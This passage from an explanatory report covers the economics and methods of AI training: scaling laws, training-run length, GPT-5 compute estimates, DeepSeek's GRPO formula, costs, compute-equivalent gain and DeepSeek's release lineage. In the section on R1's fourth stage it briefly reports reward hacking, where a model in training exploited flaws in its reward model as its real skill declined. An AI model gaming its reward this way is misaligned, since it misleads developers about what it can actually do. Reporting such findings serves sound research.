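where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments, and the loss excludes the part that no model could remove. Suppose *b* is 0.05. Ten times as much compute then cuts the loss by about 11%. A further cut of 11% takes another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original compute. Adding the same amount of compute each time would bring smaller and smaller gains.

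OpenAI staff said that each whole number in the GPT series used to mean about a hundredfold increase in compute, and they aimed for a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. A tenfold increase has to come from more chips, faster chips or a longer run. On Meta's cluster, a run with ten times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would have lasted about 670 days.

A run with ten times the compute would also have needed about 3.4 times as many tokens of text, or more than 50 trillion, because in Meta's experiments the best number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.53. OpenAI's staff said that by GPT-4.5, data had become a tighter limit than compute in some areas.

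Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed the old trend. Training with that much compute would have taken about 290 days on 100,000 H100s, assuming each chip ran at the speed Meta achieved.

### Why developers don't simply train for longer

A developer that starts a very long training run commits to the chips and methods available at the start. A rival that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can be before it is better to wait.

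In their basic model, a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline *T*, and chooses a starting date *S*. If the computation that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, the total by the deadline is proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their product is greatest when the run's length, T − S, equals 1/*g*, so faster progress makes the best run shorter. With their 2022 estimates for chips and algorithms combined, *g* was 0.822 a year and the best length was about 1.2 years. A developer with two years until its deadline would get about 16% more effective compute by waiting about nine months and training for the remaining time than by starting at once.

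Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer estimates. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips provide 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, the limit on training time is 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of about six to fourteen months. The training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and on that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

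The formula's limit is approximate because progress comes in jumps, a developer may be able to add chips during a run, and the estimate for algorithms is especially uncertain. The 2022 analysis produced limits ranging from 6.5 months to 3.6 years, depending on what it included. The formula also leaves out the risk of losing customers by releasing late, which is another reason to keep runs short.

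### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

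Epoch AI argues that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model. Before September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining compute by about ten times and keep the same performance. In its round-number example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the older methods might perform as well with $20 million and $2 million using the newer ones. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

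The new methods would have been harder to apply to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts, and a larger model takes more time and compute to produce each one. As a rough indication of the difference, OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Scaling up post-training on GPT-4.5 would also have needed more experiments and more training problems, and Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had no time for either. Anthropic's models were ahead at programming, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model, which it released as GPT-5 in August 2025.

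Epoch AI inferred both the compute figures and the motives from outside the company, but its argument about time fits the rest of the evidence well. A model with GPT-4.5's compute and GPT-5's post-training might well have been better than either, but it would have come out later.

### Whether pretraining stalled

GPT-4.5's reception led many people to conclude that pretraining had stopped working. Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model arrived two years after GPT-4 and already lagged behind competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Other companies also limited how much they scaled up training. Epoch AI estimates that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4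 used less than three times its training compute.

GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the trend in pretraining compute predicted, even though it was a disappointing product. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* draws that trend from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of one another. Because the releases were so close together, most of the difference between the models should reflect compute, not better methods. The prediction for GPT-4.5 comes from extending the trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. On this evidence, pretraining still brought the expected gain, but post-training offered a larger one for less money. OpenAI said at the launch that it expected the two approaches to complement each other.

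OpenAI later published a more direct measure of pretraining, each base model's log-perplexity, which is its average loss on text kept out of training. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in GPT-4.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If the figures are right, OpenAI's pretraining did stall for a long time in the models that most customers used, and then recovered.

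OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss per token, and these figures may not correct for that. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of text was small, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could come from the measurement. Better data or algorithms would also reduce the loss, so a lower loss does not prove that OpenAI used more compute.

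Other evidence from 2026 supports this. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model that became GPT-5.5 "a new pre-train", according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft in which Anthropic described a new tier of models larger than Opus, until then its largest. This was apparently Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in its benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that leap may have come from post-training, and Anthropic's description does not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess, based on Anthropic's supply of chips, that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP. It found no reliable estimate, but notes that 10²⁷ FLOP would roughly match the long-term trend in training compute.

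The return of larger pretraining runs doesn't by itself explain the short release intervals. If The Next Web is right that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, the two came out 420 days apart, well within Wei's one to two years. In between, OpenAI released o3 and six new version numbers in the GPT series, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4. The time between the end of pretraining and release may have shortened. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5 about a month before its release, compared with about five months for GPT-4.5. But pretraining may have ended some time before the report, so the gap could be longer.

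## How reinforcement learning improves a model without new pretraining

If OpenAI went 420 days without a fully retrained base model, most of its improvements in that period must have come from later stages of training. OpenAI has published little about those stages. DeepSeek has published much more, first in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) and then in the peer-reviewed *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which added details of the methods and costs. The simplest case is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 base model using only reinforcement learning.

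### One step of training

DeepSeek collected problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. At each training step it took 32 of these problems and had the model write 16 answers to each. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones. DeepSeek used a fixed instruction telling the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers, and put no other conditions on how the model should reason.

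A program then scored the answers, giving equal weight to correctness and proper use of the markers. The training software compared each answer's score with those of the other 15 answers to the same problem, and adjusted the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The next step began with the adjusted model.

According to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At 512 answers a step, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, and no person had to write or grade any of them.

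To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once and used them for 16 successive adjustments to the model. By the last adjustment, the model differed slightly from the version that had generated the answers, so the adjustment formula has to account for the difference.

### The GRPO objective

DeepSeek introduced its formula, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the system that chooses what to do, which here is the language model. For each answer *i* in a group, the formula gives the value

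min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × Dᵢ

and training tries to make the average of this value, over all answers and all questions, as large as possible.

The most important term is the advantage, Aᵢ, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (reward of answer *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards each correct answer and weakly away from each wrong one. Correct answers have a larger advantage when they are rarer,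 so if only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65.

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the model gave to the same answer when it wrote it. The ratio starts at 1 and changes as training updates the parameters. A correct answer has a positive advantage, so raising its ratio raises the objective.

The clip function limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With ε at 0.2, it treats any ratio above 1.2 as 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 as 0.8. Raising a correct answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value therefore brings no further benefit, and neither does cutting a wrong answer's probability by more than a fifth. But if a wrong answer has become more probable, the "min" keeps the full penalty, so training can still correct the mistake.

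DeepSeek set ε at 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, which is a very loose limit. The upper bound on the probability ratio becomes 11, and the lower bound becomes −9, which has no effect because the ratio cannot be negative. DeepSeek found that lower values of ε stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while higher values could make training unstable.

The last term, β × Dᵢ, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model in training. In full,

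Dᵢ = π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1,

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to the answer. Dᵢ is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could move a long way over the whole run.

### Why DeepSeek compared answers within a group

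The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also limits the ratio, but it estimates the advantage with a second network called a value model. This network is usually about as large as the language model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It must also predict from a partly written answer whether the finished one will be right. This is hard, and DeepSeek points out that it is especially difficult with long reasoning, where the model may later reject what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average score of the group, which requires many answers to each question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than the alternatives.

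DeepSeek tested PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual value, but came close after careful tuning. On this evidence, GRPO's main benefit is that it needs less memory and fewer trial runs to get a good result, which matters when a developer is short of time.

Other researchers soon changed the formula. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model so that the model being trained can explore more freely. The original formula gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. *PrAg-PO* (2026) instead gives every token equal weight, as most software libraries for this training now do. A developer can try changes like these on a base model it already has.

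### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The standard deviation is then zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. With or without the constant, the rewards provide no information about how to change the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, although the developer still uses compute to generate the answers it discards.

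The choice of problems therefore matters a great deal. If the model has a chance *p* of solving a problem, a group of eight contains both correct and incorrect answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 90% when *p* is 0.25, but only 8% when *p* is 0.01 and 34% when *p* is 0.95. A problem that is far too hard gives the model almost nothing to learn from, and a useful problem stops being useful once the model has mastered it. To keep improving a model this way, a developer has to keep finding harder problems with checkable answers.

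The base model also has to be good enough to succeed sometimes. DeepSeek says that V3-Base was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Although R1-Zero's post-training included no worked examples, its base model had been trained on many. Researchers disagree about how much of the resulting skill is new.

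### What R1-Zero and R1 gained

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary school students with 30 problems a year. The base model solved 15.6% of the problems on average. The January version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports 71.0% after training, and the revised version reports 77.9%. Both report 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and only its most common answer is scored.

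The gain over the base model is from about five problems to about 23, but nobody would have used the base model to solve mathematics problems. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports a score of about 40% for DeepSeek V3, presumably the fine-tuned version. That score is a fairer baseline for judging what customers gained, although V3 had already learned from an earlier R1-type model.

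To keep test problems out of the training data, DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts from the pretraining data because they shared ten-word sequences with test questions or solutions. It also took its mathematics training problems only from competitions held before 2023. A reworded copy of a problem could still get through such a filter. ARC Prize's tests provide some independent evidence that reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement. R1-Zero scored 14% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and R1, with all its added training stages, scored 15%.

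On another set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its score on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90% over the whole run. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Both the scores and the length of the answers jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. Part of the gain therefore came from letting the model write more, which makes every later answer more expensive to generate.

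R1-Zero was not a good product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied the same kind of reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. The added reward slightly reduced the model's performance.
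3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, added material on writing and general knowledge, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that covered general requests as well as reasoning.

In the fourth stage, DeepSeek had to score qualities such as helpfulness that no simple program can check, so it trained other models to predict which answers people would prefer. A model in training can learn to exploit flaws in these reward models, which is called reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's trials, the reward model's score kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Training can run much longer when a program can check the answers exactly, which helps explain why the largest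 gains from this training came in mathematics and programming.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME in the January paper, compared with 71.0% for R1-Zero. The training stages added for R1 improved mathematical performance somewhat, but their main effect was to make the model practical to use.

### What the training cost

The table compares V3's pretraining with the work on R1. The costs are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, the Nvidia chip that DeepSeek used. The figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the supplement to the Nature paper.

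| Work | Chips | Elapsed time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,048 | About 54 days | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| R1-Zero | 512 | About 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | Not stated | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 | About 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The three lines for R1-Zero and R1 add up to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000, or 5.5% of the cost of V3's pretraining. The GPU-hour total is less than a third of the half a million implied by the outside estimate that Epoch AI cited. DeepSeek's figure is the better guide because the company did the training, although outsiders can't check it.

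The $294,000 is only part of what it would cost to build R1 from scratch. The base model, V3, cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 also excludes the pilot experiments, which DeepSeek ran with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips. The V3 figure excludes earlier research too, and neither figure includes salaries.

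The table also leaves out the first R1-type model, which DeepSeek used to improve V3. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, DeepSeek trained that model from the older V2.5, so the company had already gone through the process at least once before the runs in the table.

The rental price also leaves out the cost of owning enough chips to do research. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion. The final run for R1-Zero would have used about 1% of them.

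MiniMax also ran a short reinforcement learning stage after a long and expensive training stage. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 at three weeks on 512 H800 chips, for about $530,000. Before that, MiniMax had put the model through continued pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used for all of V3's pretraining.

### How a cheap stage shortens the development cycle

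The most direct benefit of reinforcement learning is shorter training time. DeepSeek took about 54 days to pretrain V3, but about eight days to train R1-Zero and less than four to train R1. If a run goes wrong or the result is disappointing, the developer loses a week rather than two months.

Short runs on fewer chips also let a developer try several ideas at once. The cluster that pretrained V3 could run four jobs the size of R1-Zero at the same time, and could complete 24 of them in the 54 days that V3's pretraining took. A developer could vary the problems, rewards or settings between runs and release the best result. Reinforcement learning still requires preparation, and DeepSeek used a smaller model before R1-Zero, but a mistake at full size wastes far less computing time than one in pretraining.

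In the third stage of R1, DeepSeek returned to the V3-Base checkpoint and trained it on better examples. A developer can also continue from a checkpoint when a run seems to have finished. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers resumed training from an apparent plateau for another 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

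Reinforcement learning can also produce large gains early. In the same work, about 86% of the measured change in the model's internal features came in the first 50 steps. Most of that early change was in the format of the answers, and reasoning improved more slowly. A developer can get a visible improvement from a very short run, but should check whether the model is solving more problems or only formatting its answers as the test expects.

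The gains from reinforcement learning depend on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute used in both stages and fitted a formula for how pretraining changes the later course of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that applying reinforcement learning to another company's 32-billion-parameter model worked less well than training that model on R1's answers. A developer can't make up for a weak base model simply by running more reinforcement learning steps.

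DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3, but it had been working on reasoning before V3 came out, as the earlier R1-type model trained from V2.5 shows. The training times are therefore better evidence of the method's speed than the release dates. Once DeepSeek had the method, the problems and the base model, the runs for R1-Zero and R1 took less than two weeks in total.

### Amodei's argument that the gains came early

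In the same essay, Amodei explained why these improvements were arriving so quickly. He began by noting that each tenfold increase in spending on training usually brings a similar gain. In his example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips make each level of performance cheaper over time, but companies spend the savings on training better models.

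According to Amodei, companies mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, and in 2024 they also began to scale up reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Because this second stage was new, every company was still spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". He called this a "crossover point", a temporary period in which a powerful new method is still cheap to scale up.

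If every tenfold increase in spending brings a similar gain, going from $100,000 to $1 million costs an extra $900,000. A company that already spends billions on research can afford that at once, without waiting for a new data centre. Going from $100 million to $1 billion brings a similar gain but costs an extra $900 million. A company can therefore make several of the early increases in the time one later increase takes. Amodei did not discuss release dates, but his argument implies that a new training method should produce a burst of improvements when it first appears.

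He used this to explain why DeepSeek had matched OpenAI so soon. In his view, V3 was the real innovation. R1 added a second stage that largely repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, and making it from V3 was "probably very cheap". He expected that several companies with strong base models could do the same for a while, but that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

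DeepSeek's later figures support Amodei's claim about the cost, since $294,000 falls inside the range he gave. His claim about the size of the gains has less support. He gave no measurements, and DeepSeek's results come from a single small budget, so they can't show how large the gains would have been with ten times the budget. Amodei also had an interest in the matter, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and his essay argues for keeping advanced chips out of China, which is easier to argue if R1 was cheap and unsurprising.

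He may also have undervalued R1-Zero, which he did not discuss. ARC Prize considered its publication the most interesting thing DeepSeek had done, because the model relied purely on reinforcement learning. If a model can learn to reason without examples written by people, the developer doesn't have to wait for experts to write them. This is a separate reason for faster development, and it persists as spending rises.

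### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing post-training with pretraining. The unit, called compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement as post-training gives.

They calculate it in four steps. First they take the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*. Then they take its performance after the post-training improvement. Next they estimate the compute *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to reach that second level. The gain is then

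compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test, and fine-tuning raises the score to 55%. If a model without fine-tuning would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 55%, the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to published results for a range of techniques, from better prompts to training a model to use tools. Most techniques had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, outperformed a model trained with 20 times as much compute on several tests, after about 0.1% extra training. Other techniques used the extra compute when the model was run instead of during training. Generating 100 solutions and having a second model pick the best gave a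 gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

Many of these gains apply only to a narrow set of tasks, whereas more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. A calculator, for example, may improve a model's arithmetic as much as an enormous amount of pretraining would, but not help it with history at all. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, the estimated gain was above 3,900 at following instructions, but there was no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves and had little confidence in any single estimate.

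Their survey came out before reasoning models, but Epoch AI made the same calculation for those in August 2025. It fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely successor. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it actually used. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, consistent with the tenfold saving in Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

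Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. It found that the two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold gain split equally is about threefold from each. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, so customers pay more each time they use it.

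Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It assumes, for example, that o1 is GPT-4o with reasoning training and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a retrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has fully confirmed. The benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, where reasoning training works best. Even so, about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models seemed hardly better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken.

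*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a growth rate of four to five times a year for the training compute of leading models. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. Including better pretraining methods, the paper puts growth at more than tenfold a year, which shortens the time to less than a year. The estimated tenfold gain from reasoning training on tests of mathematics and science was therefore equivalent to roughly nine to eighteen months of progress in pretraining, and DeepSeek's runs took less than two weeks. But a developer gets this gain only once. The next round of reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has it, so any further gain must come from new improvements.

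## How one base model can yield several releases

Between December 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek released at least eight models that appear to descend from a single pretraining run, which produced V3-Base in about 54 days. The company described most of them in technical papers or in model cards, the short technical descriptions published with a model.

### DeepSeek's releases from V3 to V3.2

The table lists the main steps, with the scores DeepSeek reported. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

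| Release | Starting point | What DeepSeek changed | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | New pretraining run | Everything | AIME 2024: 39.6%; GPQA: 59.1% |
| R1 (January 2025) | V3-Base | Fine-tuning and reasoning RL | AIME 2024: 79.8%; GPQA: 71.5% |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | Apparently V3-Base | Post-training | Compared with V3, AIME 2024: 39.6% to 59.4%; GPQA: 59.1% to 68.4% |
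| R1-0528 (May 2025) | V3-Base | More compute and better methods in post-training | Compared with R1, AIME 2025: 70% to 87.5%; GPQA: 71.5% to 81.0% |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | V3-Base | Continued pretraining on 839 billion tokens; new post-training | Compared with V3-0324, SWE-bench Verified: 45.4% to 66.0% |
| V3.2-Exp (September 2025) | Base version of V3.1-Terminus, a minor update of V3.1 | Cheaper attention mechanism; continued pretraining on 946 billion tokens | Similar scores to V3.1-Terminus at a lower cost on long texts |
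| V3.2 (December 2025) | Apparently the same base as V3.2-Exp | More reinforcement learning, on a wider range of tasks | Compared with V3.1, AIME 2025: 88.4% to 93.1% |

Press accounts of V3-0324 disagree about what DeepSeek changed. Feng reported in *DeepSeek's upgraded foundational model excels in coding and maths* that the company had added parameters. Dataquest's *DeepSeek-V3-0324 launched on the AI development platform Hugging Face* described the structure as exactly the same as V3's. Dataquest's account is more likely, because DeepSeek built V3.1 from the original V3 base five months later, and V3.1 still has 671 billion parameters. The update probably included reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek later said it had used a method for stabilising such training since V3-0324. DeepSeek also reported that the new version's Chinese writing was closer in style to R1's.

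NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* lists V3-Base as the base model for R1-0528. DeepSeek attributed the improvement over R1 to more compute and better algorithms in post-training, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek R1-0528 arrives in powerful open source challenge to OpenAI o3*. The gain of 17.5 points on AIME 2025 equals about five more problems out of 30. DeepSeek reports that R1 used an average of 12,000 tokens per question on this test, while R1-0528 used 23,000. The Decoder took the longer answers as evidence of deeper analysis. They also mean that R1-0528 used more test-time compute, so the 17.5 points can't all be credited to better use of each token.

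R1-0528 gained little on tests of knowledge. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* reproduces DeepSeek's results, which include a fall from 30.1% to 27.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One would expect this from a model trained further on reasoning but not on much new text.

For V3.1, DeepSeek returned to the V3-Base checkpoint and trained it on many more long documents. It used 630 billion tokens, ten times as many as for the same step in V3, to extend the context window to about 32,000 tokens, and another 209 billion to extend it to about 128,000. Together, the two steps used about 6% as many tokens as V3's original pretraining. After new post-training, the model could answer either directly or after long reasoning, depending on a marker in the prompt, so customers no longer needed separate V and R models.

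In its reasoning mode, V3.1 scored about the same as R1-0528 on mathematics and science and, according to DeepSeek, responded faster. Its larger gains were in tool use. V3.1 started from V3-Base rather than from the weights of V3-0324 or R1-0528, so DeepSeek could carry over the gains from those updates only by reusing their methods and data.

DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp mainly to reduce costs. A language model normally compares each token with all the tokens before it, an operation called attention, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small added component that scores every earlier token. The main model then attends only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about one token in 64. The scoring still covers every earlier token, but it takes far less computation than full attention.

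DeepSeek added this mechanism to an existing base model. It first trained only the new component, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the old attention would have focused on. It then trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to the mechanism. DeepSeek gave V3.2-Exp and V3.1-Terminus the same post-training, so comparing them shows the mechanism's effect more clearly than most comparisons between releases would. V3.2-Exp was cheaper for customers, but the two models scored similarly on standard benchmarks, and users of a public ranking site rated them about equally.

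The final V3.2 combined the cheaper design with much more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. It acknowledges that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading commercial models, attributes this to less total training compute, and plans to address it with more pretraining. A developer can keep improving an old base for a year, but some weaknesses may remain until it trains a new one.

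### Combining specialists in one release

A developer can train several skills in parallel. For V3.2, DeepSeek made specialist models from copies of the same base and trained each with its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists covered mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general tool use, software engineering with tools, and web search, in addition to writing and general questions.

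DeepSeek then used the specialists to generate answers in their own fields and trained the final model on those answers, a method called distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the distilled model scored only slightly below each specialist, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. In that last stage, DeepSeek trained reasoning, tool use and general helpfulness together. Training them one at a time can make a model lose earlier skills as it learns later ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

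This arrangement should suit frequent releases. Separate teams can work on programming and web search at the same time, and an improvement to the programming specialist can reach customers after another round of distillation and joint training. The main drawback is that the developer has to run many reinforcement learning jobs instead of one.

Another way to combine models is to merge their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the parameters of two models, the merged model has parameters

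θ_merged = w × θ_A + (1 − w) × θ_B,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1. With *w* at 0.5, a parameter that is 0.30 in one model and 0.34 in the other becomes 0.32. Merging needs no further training, so it takes little computation. But the models must have the same structure, and they usually need to come from the same base, because otherwise parameters in the same position may do unrelated jobs. The merged model can also turn out worse than either original, so the developer has to test it. The Olmo 3 team merged checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used distillation to combine its specialists, and distillation also works between models of different sizes.

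### Using one version to train the next

Distillation also links successive releases. DeepSeek used an R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning while keeping control of the style and length of V3's answers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

For V3.2, DeepSeek used its models to create new problems as well as answers. The company assembled about 85,000 tasks for training the model to use tools. Agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with software, did much of this work. They ran on V3.2 itself, presumably an early version.

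For software tasks, DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with the changes that had fixed the bugs. An agent tried to install each program and run its tests. DeepSeek kept a problem only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any test that had passed. This and further filtering left 24,667 tasks with automatic checks.

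To create web search tasks, one agent explored an obscure subject and wrote questions about it, several others tried to answer them, and another checked all the answers. DeepSeek kept a question only when the reference answer was correct and every attempted answer was wrong. The 50,275 search tasks were therefore hard for the models that helped create them.

An agent also created 1,827 small artificial settings with their own data and tools. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and the meal budget depends on the hotel's price. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check one. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward.

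On a sample of 50 of these invented tasks, V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time on its first attempt and GPT-5 62%. DeepSeek then trained an early version of V3.2 on invented tasks alone, and its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use. Training only on programming and search did not improve those scores. A developer can therefore use a model to create useful training tasks that the model itself usually fails, without collecting new text for pretraining. The tasks are still only as good as their automatic checks, and they may not resemble the work customers want done.

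### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1 and o3

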